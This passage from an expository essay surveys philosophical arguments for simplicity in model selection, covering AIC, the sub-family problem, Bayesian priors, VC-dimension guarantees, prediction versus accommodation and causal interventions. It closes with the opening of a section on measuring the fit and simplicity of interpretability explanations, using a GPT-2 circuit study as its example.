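A network biased toward simple functions predicts well only if the pattern it must learn is simple in the relevant sense. People who defend simplicity as a guide to truth seem to need a similar assumption, that nature as a whole is simple, and it is hard to see what evidence could support it. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober tried to explain why simplicity matters without any such assumption, and much of the later debate is about how much their explanation covers.

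### An argument that doesn't need a simple world

Philosophers had traditionally held that data cannot show which family of curves to use, so prior probabilities, a background theory or simplicity itself must settle the matter. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, Forster and Sober reply that Akaike's result lets the data bear on the choice. Their argument has three steps:

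1. A scientist choosing a family of curves wants its best-fitting member to predict new data accurately.
2. That member's fit to the old data overstates its accuracy on new data, and the overstatement grows with the number of adjustable parameters.
3. The scientist should therefore correct each family's fit before comparing them, which will sometimes favour a simpler family that fits worse.

The argument does not require the true curve to be simple. For least squares, the overstatement is the same whatever the true curve is. But the argument does assume that new data come from the same source as the old, and therefore that nature is uniform in some respect.

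Forster and Sober apply the same reasoning to unified theories. Suppose a scientist fits separate lines of pressure against temperature to readings from ten sealed pots of gas. The ten lines have twenty coefficients in total. A unified theory, on which the pressure in every pot would reach zero at the same temperature, has only eleven, one slope for each pot and the shared temperature. If the two fit equally well, the unified theory has an AIC score 18 units lower.

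In exchange, they give up the claim that simplicity is itself a sign of truth, since a false theory can have the best score.

### A family with only one curve

Forster and Sober also raised a problem for their own view. If the noise variance is known to be 1, AIC is the residual sum of squares plus twice the number of coefficients, apart from a constant. Suppose the experimenter fits a degree-nine polynomial and then treats the resulting curve as a separate family with only one member. This family has no adjustable parameters, so it incurs no penalty.

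| Family | Adjustable coefficients | Residual sum of squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | 108 | 112 |
| Cubics | 4 | 100 | 108 |
| Degree nine | 10 | 92 | 112 |
| The best degree-nine curve alone | 0 | 92 | 92 |

The new family scores much better. She could do the same with the degree-99 polynomial that passes through every point, which would score zero. If AIC could be used this way, the best-fitting curve would always be chosen, and simplicity would not affect the choice. Philosophers call this the sub-family problem.

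Forster and Sober answered with an analogy. Someone weighs an object at 7 kilograms on a kitchen scale, tosses a coin, and adds 10 for heads or subtracts 10 for tails. The result is right on average, but if the coin lands heads, we know 17 is too high. Similarly, they argue, AIC is right on average for any fixed curve, but we know its score is too good for a family with few parameters whose best curve lies very close to the data.

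Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, object that this answer seems to reject too much. If a physicist had theoretical reasons to propose one exact curve before anyone took a measurement, and the data then fell close to it, her family would also have no parameters and an excellent fit. But in her case the fit would be impressive evidence for the curve.

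They separate the two cases by asking what each scientist would have scored if the data had come out differently. The physicist would have scored the same curve, but the experimenter would have written down a different one to fit those data. Her method's scores are therefore too good on average, by exactly the penalty she avoided. Her curve is the one the degree-nine family supplies, so its estimated squared error on 100 fresh responses is 112, not 92.

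They checked this by simulating ten million data sets of 100 points each from a known curve of degree five. They scored the results on a scale where the penalty for each parameter is one unit, half the penalty in AIC. Families built around the best-fitting cubic after the data were generated had scores that were too good by 3.999 units on average, about one for each of the cubic's four coefficients. They also scored one fixed cubic, chosen in advance because it was close to the true curve. In data sets where the best-fitting cubic happened to land near it, the fixed cubic led the whole cubic family by 3.22 units on average, and only 0.43 of that lead was error.

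Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that AIC and BIC are reliable only if the scientist has a positive reason, independent of the current data, to consider each candidate. This requirement rules out listing every possible cubic as a separate family, which would again lead to choosing whichever curve fits best. It also means that a scientist may fix a parameter instead of counting it only if she has independent grounds for its value. The experimenter with the gas may fix the temperature of zero pressure at −273 degrees Celsius if she takes that value from earlier physics, but not if she got it from her own readings.

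This reply solves the problem, but it makes the original argument depend on more than AIC. AIC can correct the fit of each family of models on a list, but the scientist has to justify the list some other way.

### Newton's agreeing measurements

Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, accept AIC as a useful tool but argue that predictive accuracy, which Akaike defined as expected performance on a repetition of the same experiment, misses part of what evidence can show. In one of their examples, the true curve is a single hump, 10e^(−x²), and the data all have x between −1 and 1. A constant plus four waves fits these data well and predicts further data from that range well. But the waves repeat every two units, so at x = 2 the fitted curve returns to its height at zero, about 10, while the true curve has fallen to about 0.2.

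Their main example comes from astronomy. Kepler found that a planet's period T is proportional to its average distance R from the sun raised to the power 3/2. A quartic polynomial in R, with five adjustable coefficients, also fits the six planets that Newton knew. When fitted by least squares to Myrvold and Harper's figures, the quartic is within about half a day of every period, whereas Kepler's law, scaled to the Earth, is off by about six weeks for Saturn. If all future data were further measurements of the same six planets, the quartic would have the higher predictive accuracy. But for a planet at the distance of Uranus, then undiscovered, the quartic gives a period of about 170 years, while Kepler's law gives the correct period of 84 years.

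Myrvold and Harper think Newton already had good grounds for trusting the law outside the range of his data, because he could use the orbits to measure a cause, the sun's pull. If that pull weakens with the square of distance, each planet's orbit gives an estimate of the acceleration that any body would have at a given distance from the sun. At seven times the Earth's distance, the six estimates run from 0.8055 to 0.8120 Earth distances per year squared, a spread of less than one percent.

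Newton could also measure the exponent from a single orbit. If the pull varies as distance to the power γ, and the planet's closest point to the sun moves forward by p degrees on each revolution, then

γ = (360/(360 + p))² − 3

With no forward movement, γ is exactly −2. A movement of one degree per revolution would make it −2.0055, so observing almost no movement measures γ precisely. The result agrees with the value found by comparing different planets. The coefficients of the quartic have no such meaning and can't be measured in a second way.

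The philosopher Howard Stein challenged this account with a hypothetical rival law that matches the inverse-square law at the distances the six planets cover but differs wildly everywhere else. The rival fits Newton's data equally well, and AIC cannot reject it. Myrvold and Harper reply that the rival loses the agreeing measurements and provides no measurements of any causal quantity of its own. They think astronomers could reasonably have dismissed it even before 1759, when Halley's comet, which passes through a far wider range of distances, returned as Newton's theory predicted.

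A defender of AIC can account for some of this. A theory with a separate constant for each planet has six adjustable constants where Newton's has one, so AIC rewards Newton's theory for unifying them. But AIC only estimates how well the theory will predict more observations of those six planets. To extend the law to empty regions of space, Newton also had to believe that he was measuring a single field of force that exists between the planets as well as at them. Myrvold and Harper acknowledge that this belief is what justifies the extrapolation. Stein's rival law is still logically possible, so their argument depends on whether agreement among measurements can support the belief by itself or only together with other beliefs about how forces behave.

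### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

The philosopher John Norton gives the second answer and generalises it. In his view, when scientists appeal to simplicity, they are relying on background facts about the subject, and those facts justify their choice. A physicist fits a straight line to the pressure of a gas because of what she knows about gases. For the height of the tide, she would fit a sum of waves with periods taken from the motions of the sun and moon, even though a straight line has fewer parameters.

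Norton also thinks Forster and Sober generalized too far from AIC. AIC solves the specific problem of finding a relation hidden by random noise, but the choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's did not depend on noise. Sterkenburg describes a current consensus that model selection offers only limited lessons for such cases, though he still considers model selection worth studying because so much science relies on statistics.

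Norton's view explains why Fatollahi and Alishahi's requirement is so important, since an independent reason to consider a curve is usually a background fact. His view is less helpful early in an investigation, when few such facts are known. Someone who knows only that her readings are noisy and independent can still use AIC or cross-validation to avoid overfitting. The background facts also came from earlier inferences, and Norton has to say what supported those. He can point to still earlier facts, but they don't give a critic a general justification for preferring simple theories.

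### Giving simple hypotheses a higher prior probability

Bayesians can directly express Swinburne's view that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true by giving them higher prior probabilities. This differs from the Occam factor, which penalises flexible models even if all models start out equally probable.

Nested models pose one difficulty. The cubic family includes every straight line, so whatever the prior or the data, the true curve is at least as likely to belong to that family as to be a line. A Bayesian can instead compare the lines with the cubics that are not lines. Forster and Sober object that this answers a different question, because scientists prefer the line to the cubic family as a whole. Fatollahi and Alishahi call the objection fair and know of no fully satisfactory answer. The objection seems less serious for an experimenter who wants to know whether the relation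 bends, since she wants to compare lines with curves that bend.

Even equal priors can favor particular values. Someone who gives the fair coin and the biased coin a probability of one half each has put half of her belief on a bias of exactly 0.5 and none on any other exact value, such as 0.5037. That may be sensible, since people make coins to be fair, but it needs a reason like this. A Bayesian avoids the sub-family problem in the same way, by giving an exact curve a positive prior probability only when there is a reason to. Under a smooth prior over cubics, each exact curve starts with a probability of zero and stays there however well it fits. If a theory had given one exact curve a positive probability beforehand, the same fit would be strong evidence for it.

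The Bayesian also has to choose a measure of simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes theories that posit fewer entities, causes or processes from theories with fewer adjustable parameters, fewer extraneous assumptions or a more unified explanation. These kinds of simplicity can conflict. For example, positing an undiscovered planet adds an entity but may let an astronomer keep a law with fewer parameters.

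Simplicity also depends on the language in which we state a hypothesis. Kepler's third law is a curve if we plot orbital period T against orbital radius R, but a straight line with a slope of 3/2 if we plot their logarithms. A prior that favours straight lines therefore favours the law if we use logarithms but otherwise counts against it. More generally, Sterkenburg points out that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language in which it is complex.

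One argument for simplicity priors is meant to work without choosing a language, but it gives no reason to prefer the line to the cubic. The probabilities of infinitely many rival hypotheses must add up to at most one, so no more than 100 of them can have a probability of 1 percent or higher. If the hypotheses are listed from simple to complex, their probabilities must therefore approach zero. The same is true of a list in any other order, and the tenth hypothesis can still be more probable than the first.

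Bayesians who defend such priors mostly have to concede that they are assuming simple hypotheses are more probable. The assumption does little harm if the rivals predict different things, because enough data will outweigh any prior that isn't zero. But if two hypotheses predict exactly the same things, the data never change the odds between them, so the prior alone determines which is more probable.

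### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher who studies methods of learning, wants to connect simplicity with truth without assuming that the truth is probably simple. He asks how often a scientist would have to change her answer before reaching the truth.

Suppose a scientist wants to know the degree of a polynomial, and the maximum error of her readings shrinks as her instruments improve. A slight bend may go undetected for years, but once her readings rule out every straight line, no later data can make one fit. However, no amount of data can prove that there is no bend. If she always reports the lowest degree that fits within the error, and the true polynomial is a cubic, she will change her answer at most twice, from a line to a quadratic and then to a cubic.

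A rival announces a cubic at the start, although the data look straight. If they go on looking straight, he must eventually switch to the line, or he would be wrong forever if the line is true. Later readings may then reveal a quadratic bend, and after that a cubic one, so he changes his answer three times and ends up back at the cubic. Kelly proves in a general setting that anyone who is sure to reach the truth in the end, but who picks a more complex answer than the data call for, faces extra changes of mind in the worst case.

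The argument concerns only the worst case. If the truth is a cubic and both bends show up early, the rival is right from the beginning and never changes his mind. The argument also doesn't show that the scientist's current answer is true or probably true, or how long she will have to wait for the right one. Kelly accepts these limits because he thinks no method could do better without assuming where the truth lies. In his account, which answers count as simpler depends on the question and the data that could bear on it, so a scientist who asked a different question might get a different order.

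Sterkenburg reports that Kelly also criticises accounts based on prediction. Kelly argues that Ockham's razor should help us find the true theory, whereas overfitting matters only to someone who passively predicts more data from the same source. People act on their theories, and their actions can change that source. He also thinks that a link between simplicity and truth should not depend on noise. Sterkenburg accepts these points but treats them as limits on his own argument, which is about prediction.

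### What a guarantee of accuracy requires

Sterkenburg's 2025 argument is about when someone can trust a training error. His later paper illustrates it with an imaginary project to count sea bass passing an underwater camera. A program measures the size and brightness of the main object in each photograph, so each photograph becomes a point in a square. A learning method must then draw a boundary between sea bass and everything else.

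Suppose every straight boundary's error rate on the training photographs is within 2 percentage points of its true error rate. The boundary with the fewest training mistakes then has a true error at most 2 points above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best straight boundary's training error, which is at most 2 points above the best boundary's true error. The chosen boundary's true error is therefore at most 4 points higher than the best boundary's. The project has two guarantees, that training error indicates true error and that the method finds nearly the best hypothesis in its class.

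Both hold with high probability, for every possible source of independent examples, only if the class has a finite VC dimension, the measure of capacity described earlier. The lower the dimension, the stronger the guarantees. Sterkenburg builds his argument on this theorem:

1. To have the two guarantees, one must keep the class of hypotheses simple.
2. One should aim to have the two guarantees.
3. Therefore, one should aim to keep the class of hypotheses simple.

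If simplicity means low capacity, the first premise is a mathematical result. Sterkenburg himself identifies the second premise as the weak point. If the designer followed the argument to the extreme, she would choose a class with a single hypothesis, which would have excellent guarantees but leave nothing to learn. She has to use what she already knows about sea bass to limit how far she follows the advice, because a class that is too simple may leave out every good boundary.

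The argument also gives no reason to prefer smooth or short hypotheses in themselves. A class of ten wiggly boundaries has a low capacity because it has only ten members, and its guarantees are as strong as those for any other ten boundaries. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in 1978 that he would have got identical results with an arbitrary set of hypotheses of the same size. Simple hypotheses often come in small classes, since there are fewer short descriptions than long ones, but the guarantee comes from the size of the class.

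The second guarantee concerns only the best hypothesis in the chosen class. If sea bass are medium-sized and the other fish are either smaller or larger, the best straight boundary might be wrong 30 percent of the time, and the method would find a boundary about that bad. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made this objection in 1999, pointing out that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose before seeing the data. Sterkenburg agrees, and accepts the proofs that no learning method works well in every situation. He argues that people always start an investigation with some beliefs, and that the theory helps them learn more from there.

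The first guarantee is still useful if the class is bad, because the training error will also be around 30 percent and the designer can try another class. But it describes how reliable the procedure is before anyone draws a sample, and doesn't directly give the probability that a particular low training error is misleading.

### Trading fit for simplicity

Someone who doesn't know which class to choose can consider several at once. In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg extends the argument to structural risk minimisation, a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974. The designer lists a sequence of classes, such as boundaries of degree one, two, three and so on, and gives each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most one. The method then selects the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty, which is proportional to

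√((d − ln w − ln δ)/m)

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, w is its weight, m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The class of degree-k boundaries, where either side can be the positive one, has a VC dimension of k + 2. We can set the weight of degree k to 1/2ᵏ, δ to 0.05 and the constant of proportionality to 1. Suppose the training errors are 12, 10 and 9.5 percent.

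| Boundary | Training error | Penalty, 10,000 examples | Sum | Penalty, 1,000,000 examples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12.0% | 2.6 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| Cubic | 10.0% | 3.2 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| Degree nine | 9.5% | 4.5 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 examples, the method selects the cubic even though its fit is half a percentage point worse, but with a million examples and the same training errors, it selects the degree-nine polynomial.

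Sterkenburg claims that anyone who wants guarantees of this kind must give up some fit for simplicity, and that this requirement is neither a mere liking for simplicity nor an assumption that the truth is simple. The weights favour low degrees, which could look like such an assumption, but they don't fully explain why the line has the smaller penalty in this example. If the line and the degree-nine boundary swapped weights, the line would still have the smaller penalty with 10,000 examples, 3.5 against 3.8. Weights tilted further towards the degree-nine boundary would reverse the order, so the designer's choice of weights still matters.

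The extension also weakens the guarantee. With a single class of limited capacity, the designer can calculate beforehand how many examples she needs. Polynomials of all degrees together have unlimited capacity, so the number depends on how complex a boundary the problem requires, which she doesn't know. And the method still cannot find a good boundary if none of the classes she listed contains one.

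Large neural networks are hard to fit into either version, since many are flexible enough to match random labels yet still predict well when trained on real ones. Sterkenburg concedes that the advice to start with a simple class hardly applies in deep learning, where researchers choose rich, general-purpose networks and make few explicit assumptions about the data. He thinks simplicity still matters during training, through penalties that give up some fit for a simpler result.

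### When complex models serve science better

Dubova and colleagues conclude in a 2025 review that complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress. They see simplicity mainly as a stand-in for other things scientists want, such as accurate predictions, models that people can interpret, useful directions for new research and economical use of resources. A simple model often provides several of these at once, but when it doesn't, scientists should aim directly for the one they need.

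Complex models have gained the most in prediction. The review cites the success of highly complex models in protein folding and climate forecasting, and the discovery that models with more parameters than data points can predict well. It also stresses that scientific models are nearly always wrong in some respect, and that many phenomena change with their context. For example, a simple model of how people make decisions may fit one laboratory task well but fail on the next because it leaves out whatever differs between the tasks. Collecting more data from the first task would not reveal the omission.

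Some of the disagreement with Sterkenburg disappears once we specify what simplicity means. He defends simplicity as a limit on the patterns a model can fit, which, as he notes, Dubova and colleagues call "parsimony by constraints". A model with millions of parameters can be parsimonious in this sense if other restrictions keep it from fitting most patterns.

Dubova and colleagues think simple and complex models can complement each other, and they do not recommend complexity as a general rule either. An experimenter could first fit a very flexible model to find out how accurately anyone can predict the pressure of her gas, and then look for a short equation that comes close. If the best short equation does much worse, she has learned that it leaves out something real, though she may still want it for reasoning about the gas.

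## How do distinct predictions decide between models that fit equally well?

Arguments about simplicity matter most when two models fit the data about equally well. Scientists can often avoid these arguments by measuring something the models predict differently. Holding back part of the existing data, as in cross-validation, rarely helps, because models that agree throughout the range of the existing data also agree about the held-back points.

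AIC doesn't help either, because it assumes new data come from the same source as the old. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, points out that this assumption covers the input values as well as the relation between the variables. According to *Parsimony*, Forster therefore describes AIC as a method for interpolation, not extrapolation.

### Measuring where two curves disagree

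Suppose one scientist claims that y = x and another that y = x + 0.1x³. Both fixed their curves in advance, so there are no parameters to fit. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. For inputs between −1 and 1, the curves are never more than 0.1 apart, so the noise hides the difference. At x = 3, they are 2.7 apart.

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one curve over the other. An observation misses the true curve by its noise, e, and the false curve by e plus or minus the difference between the curves, d. The two squared misses therefore differ by d² plus or minus 2de, and the second term averages zero. Dividing by twice the noise variance gives

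expected log-likelihood ratio = d²/(2 × noise variance)

Here d is 0.1x³, so the ratio is 0.02x⁶.

| x | Distance between curves | Expected log-likelihood ratio | Chance that one observation favours the false curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 14.6 | 0.3% |

One observation at x = 3 provides as much evidence as 729 observations at x = 1. To expect a log-likelihood ratio of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1, the scientists would need 150 observations at x = 1, or about 1,050 spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single observation at x = 3 typically gives odds of about two million to one. If they instead tested both curves on 100 held-back points spread evenly between −1 and 1, the false curve would score better about 35 percent of the time.

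A good test therefore uses inputs where the models' predictions differ by a lot compared with the noise, even if those inputs are inconvenient. If the standard deviation of the noise were five times as large at x = 3 as at x = 1, one observation at x = 3 would still distinguish the models as well as 29 at x = 1.

The test works so well because the second scientist named an exact curve. If he had claimed only that y = x + cx³ for some number c, he could respond to a reading of 3.0 at x = 3 by setting c to zero. The test also requires that both scientists intend their curves to hold at x = 3. A forecaster who will only need predictions between −1 and 1 has little reason to run it, since using the false curve would raise her expected squared error only from 0.25 to about 0.2514.

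### Predicting a fact or building a theory to fit it

Some philosophers think a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the scientist used it to build the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, defines a theory as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without having been designed to. On this definition, a theory can predict a fact that everyone already knew.

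The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. That reason makes the hypothesis more credible, regardless of whether the hypothesis or the data came first.

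The philosopher Colin Howson used an urn of black and white tickets to refute the most extreme position, that data can never support a theory built to fit them. If someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and 400 are black, she may propose that about 40 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though she built it from them.

Prediction seems to matter in a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the irregular sequence of results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out right. Most people would trust the second person far more about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a method that works.

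Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now both people seem about equally credible when they say that toss 100 will be tails, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concludes that we want to know whether something connects the first 99 results to the next one. A successful prediction is evidence of a connection when we cannot see one ourselves.

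Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If we can calculate both theories' AIC scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. If we don't know what the theories are or how the two scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

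The regression formulas given earlier show how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed, the noise variance is 1, and Penny fits a correct model to 50 points. Her expected squared error on new points is 1.09 with 4 coefficients and 5.4 with 40. If her error on 50 further points is close to 1, she almost certainly didn't use 40 coefficients. If Annie used 40 coefficients on all 100 points, her training error would be about 0.6, which would look excellent to someone who didn't know the noise variance, but her expected error on new points would be 1.7.

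But predicting leaves Penny less data for fitting. If she and Annie fit the same four coefficients, Annie's expected error is 1.04 and Penny's is 1.09 until Penny refits her model to all the data. Dellsén describes a different advantage of accommodation. A scientist who has already published a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate or invent data to confirm it, but she can't have faked data to fit a hypothesis that nobody had yet proposed. He doesn't think this cancels the advantages of prediction, since a theory can have both kinds of support.

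### Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, explained a known observation and correctly predicted a new one. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's closest point to the sun moves forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. It also implies that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Nobody had measured such bending until two British expeditions photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919.

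Someone who thinks a theory can predict only facts discovered after it would count the starlight but not Mercury. Dellsén counts Mercury too, because its orbit seems to have played no part in constructing the theory. The philosopher Alan Musgrave also counted it, but because the best rival theory did not straightforwardly imply Mercury's motion. His reason fits the example of the two curves better, because the log-likelihood ratio depends on what each theory implies about a fact, not on when anyone learned it.

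Newton's theory could account for Mercury's orbit if an unseen planet nearer the sun, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury, as the astronomer Urbain Leverrier proposed in 1859. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* treats Newton's theory with Vulcan and Einstein's theory without it as equally compatible with the data until 1919. They may have fit equally well, but, as in Jefferys and Berger's analysis, Newton's supporters could adjust Vulcan's size and orbit, while Einstein's theory had nothing to adjust. The philosopher John Worrall argues that data used to set an adjustable quantity support the resulting theory only if there is independent support for its core. By this standard, Mercury's orbit was good evidence for Einstein's theory but gave no new support to Newton's.

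The bending of starlight was a better test because Newton's supporters couldn't explain it by proposing Vulcan. A small planet would hardly affect light passing the sun, and Newtonian gravity acting on particles of light would bend them only about half as much as Einstein's theory predicts. The result would have separated the theories just as well if someone had measured it in 1850. The historian Stephen Brush has argued that physicists' assessment of general relativity does not show that they gave the bending extra weight for being a new discovery.

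### Which assumption failed?

The eclipse expeditions produced three results, and one, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to contradict Einstein. The astronomers rejected it because they concluded the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Someone who doubted the theory might have seen this as an excuse.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out that a hypothesis implies an observation only when scientists combine it with auxiliary assumptions, for example about their instruments and about what else could affect the result. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Leverrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. Astronomers found the eighth, Neptune, in 1846. Leverrier also proposed an unseen planet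 to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist.

Even a small chance of instrument failure can greatly weaken a test between the two curves. If an observation at x = 3 comes out at 5.7, exactly on the cubic, it favours the cubic over the line by about two million to one, provided that the instrument works properly there. If there is a 1 percent chance that the instrument fails at x = 3 and gives a reading anywhere between 0 and 10, the odds drop to about 790 to 1, because instrument failure is then by far the most likely cause of that reading if the line is true.

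The usual reply is to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. If the scientist checks the instrument against a known standard and reduces the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000, the odds rise to about 77,000 to 1. Taking more readings with the same instrument would help less, since a faulty instrument may be wrong in the same way every time. Adams and Leverrier calculated where the new planet should be, and their assumption passed a separate test when observers found it there. Observers also looked for Vulcan and reported several sightings, but none was confirmed.

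Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends the rejection of the Sobral result, arguing that the astronomers had good evidence, independent of their wish to save the theory, that the mirror was faulty. Robert Hudson counters that they had legitimate reasons to think the result might be reliable. Mayo replies that it was suspect enough to discard. Both accept that the decision should depend on evidence about the mirror.

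Separate tests rely on assumptions of their own, so a determined critic can always blame another assumption for a failed prediction. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs, even by claiming to have hallucinated. Laudan answers in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that this shows only what is logically possible, not what is reasonable. Duhem would have agreed. He praised the physicist Jean Biot, who had long defended the theory that light consists of particles, for giving it up after Léon Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water. Logic alone didn't force Biot to give up the theory, since the failed prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

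Duhem also objected that refuting one hypothesis doesn't establish its rival. Light might be neither particles nor waves, and he asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Likewise, a reading of 5.7 at x = 3 counts against y = x, but it fits the cubic and y = x + 0.3x² equally well. An observation at x = −3 would distinguish between these two curves, which are 5.4 apart there. Scientists can keep eliminating rivals this way, but only those that somebody has thought of.

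### Reversing the direction of cause

Some models make the same predictions for every observation that a scientist could make by watching, however far she extends the range of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, aggressive children may prefer such games, or something else, such as being bullied, may cause both.

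Let X be the time a child spends on the games and Y the child's aggression, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. In one model, X causes Y, with Y equal to 0.6X plus noise of variance 0.64. In the other, Y causes X, with X equal to 0.6Y plus noise of the same variance. Both models imply the same joint distribution of X and Y, so any set of observations has the same likelihood under both. They also have the same number of parameters, so their AIC and BIC scores are equal however many children are observed.

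The models predict different results when a researcher intervenes, setting a variable to a chosen value and overriding whatever normally determines it. Suppose she picks children at random and sets their playing time to two standard deviations above average. If X causes Y, their aggression should average 1.2. If Y causes X, it should stay at 0, because changing playing time doesn't change its cause. The expected log-likelihood ratio is about 0.76 per child if X causes Y and 1.18 if Y causes X, so three or four children would be enough to expect odds of about 20 to 1 for the correct model.

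Separating all three explanations takes two kinds of intervention.

| Explanation | Setting X changes Y | Setting Y changes X |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Yes | No |
| Y causes X | No | Yes |
| Something else causes both | No | No |

In practice, nobody can easily set a child's aggression to a chosen level, so researchers might rule out the first explanation but be unable to decide between the others. Duhem's problem also arises again, because an intervention may change more than the researcher intends. Children who spend more time on violent games may sleep less, and the lack of sleep could make them aggressive. The researcher could check this by measuring their sleep, or by having a comparison group play peaceful games for the same amount of time.

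Researchers can sometimes infer the direction of causation from observations alone if the relation is curved or the noise isn't normally distributed, but they must make further assumptions about the form of the relation. Interventions require fewer such assumptions and are unusually easy in a neural network, where researchers can set internal values directly.

### When no observation can separate the rivals

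Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space, but he realised that his laws predict the same motions if it is drifting at any constant velocity. We could not tell these possibilities apart by measuring bodies within the universe or intervening on them. Philosophers call such theories empirically equivalent.

The philosopher John Earman finds this example uninteresting because all the versions describe the same kinds of things. He prefers the example of a rival to Newton's theory that predicts exactly the same orbits but replaces gravitational force with a curved geometry that bodies follow. Such examples are rare in science, but artificial ones are easy to make. For instance, one can claim that everything a theory implies about observable things is true but the theory itself is false. Tulodziecki points out that this trick works against any claim that goes beyond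 the evidence, so it doesn't reveal a special weakness in science.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that two empirically equivalent theories can differ in support, because evidence can support one of them indirectly, through a broader theory that implies it. In their example, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, called Brownian motion, supported atomic theory by supporting statistical mechanics, even though atomic theory alone did not imply the motion. Samir Okasha objects that their argument combines principles about evidence that cannot all be true. Even if the argument works, it helps only when one of the rivals belongs to a larger, well-tested theory.

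If nothing of that kind favours either rival, preferring the simpler one cannot improve predictions, because both make the same ones. Forster and Sober's defence of simplicity therefore doesn't apply here. A penalty on parameters doesn't apply either, because the universe's velocity, like the redundant parameter in the three-parameter straight line, doesn't affect any prediction.

A preference for simplicity could instead mean leaving out claims that nobody can test. *Parsimony* distinguishes a theory that doesn't mention an extra cause from one that denies the cause exists. Newton's laws with no claim about absolute velocity are at least as probable as the same laws with the claim that the universe is at rest, because the second theory includes every claim in the first and adds another. Omitting the claim therefore can't make the theory less probable, but it gives no reason to choose between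 rest and motion. Someone who thinks the universe might have any velocity has no reason to bet on exactly zero, even though zero is the simplest value to write down.

Bas van Fraassen recommends a similar restraint about all scientific theories. He thinks scientists need to believe only what a theory implies about observable things, so they can use whichever equivalent theory is more convenient without believing what it says about unobservable things. Someone who agrees with Swinburne would believe the simpler one. Quine regarded simplicity as a practical reason for choosing a theory but denied that such reasons are separate from evidence.

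Scientists may also find one of two equivalent theories easier to extend. A physicist who thinks of gravity as a force will probably try different extensions from one who thinks of it as geometry. The extended theories may then predict different observations, and a measurement could decide between them.

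## How are fit and simplicity measured for an explanation of a network?

Researchers can change almost anything inside a neural network, whereas an astronomer cannot move a planet to test a theory of its orbit. Researchers can run the network on any input, read every activation and replace any activation with a value they choose. The measurements also contain little noise, because a network normally computes the same activations whenever it gets the same input.

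If only fit mattered, a complete list of the network's weights would be a perfect explanation. Unlike the degree-99 polynomial, which overfits by passing through every point, the list would also predict the network's output on new inputs perfectly. But nobody can understand millions of numbers. Researchers want a shorter description of what the network does, so they have to measure both how well an explanation matches the network and how simple it is.

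### A circuit for choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a text-predicting network, completes sentences that mention two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The network gives every possible next word a score called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

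A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and Wang and colleagues' circuit includes 26 of them. Some of these 26 detect that the name "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

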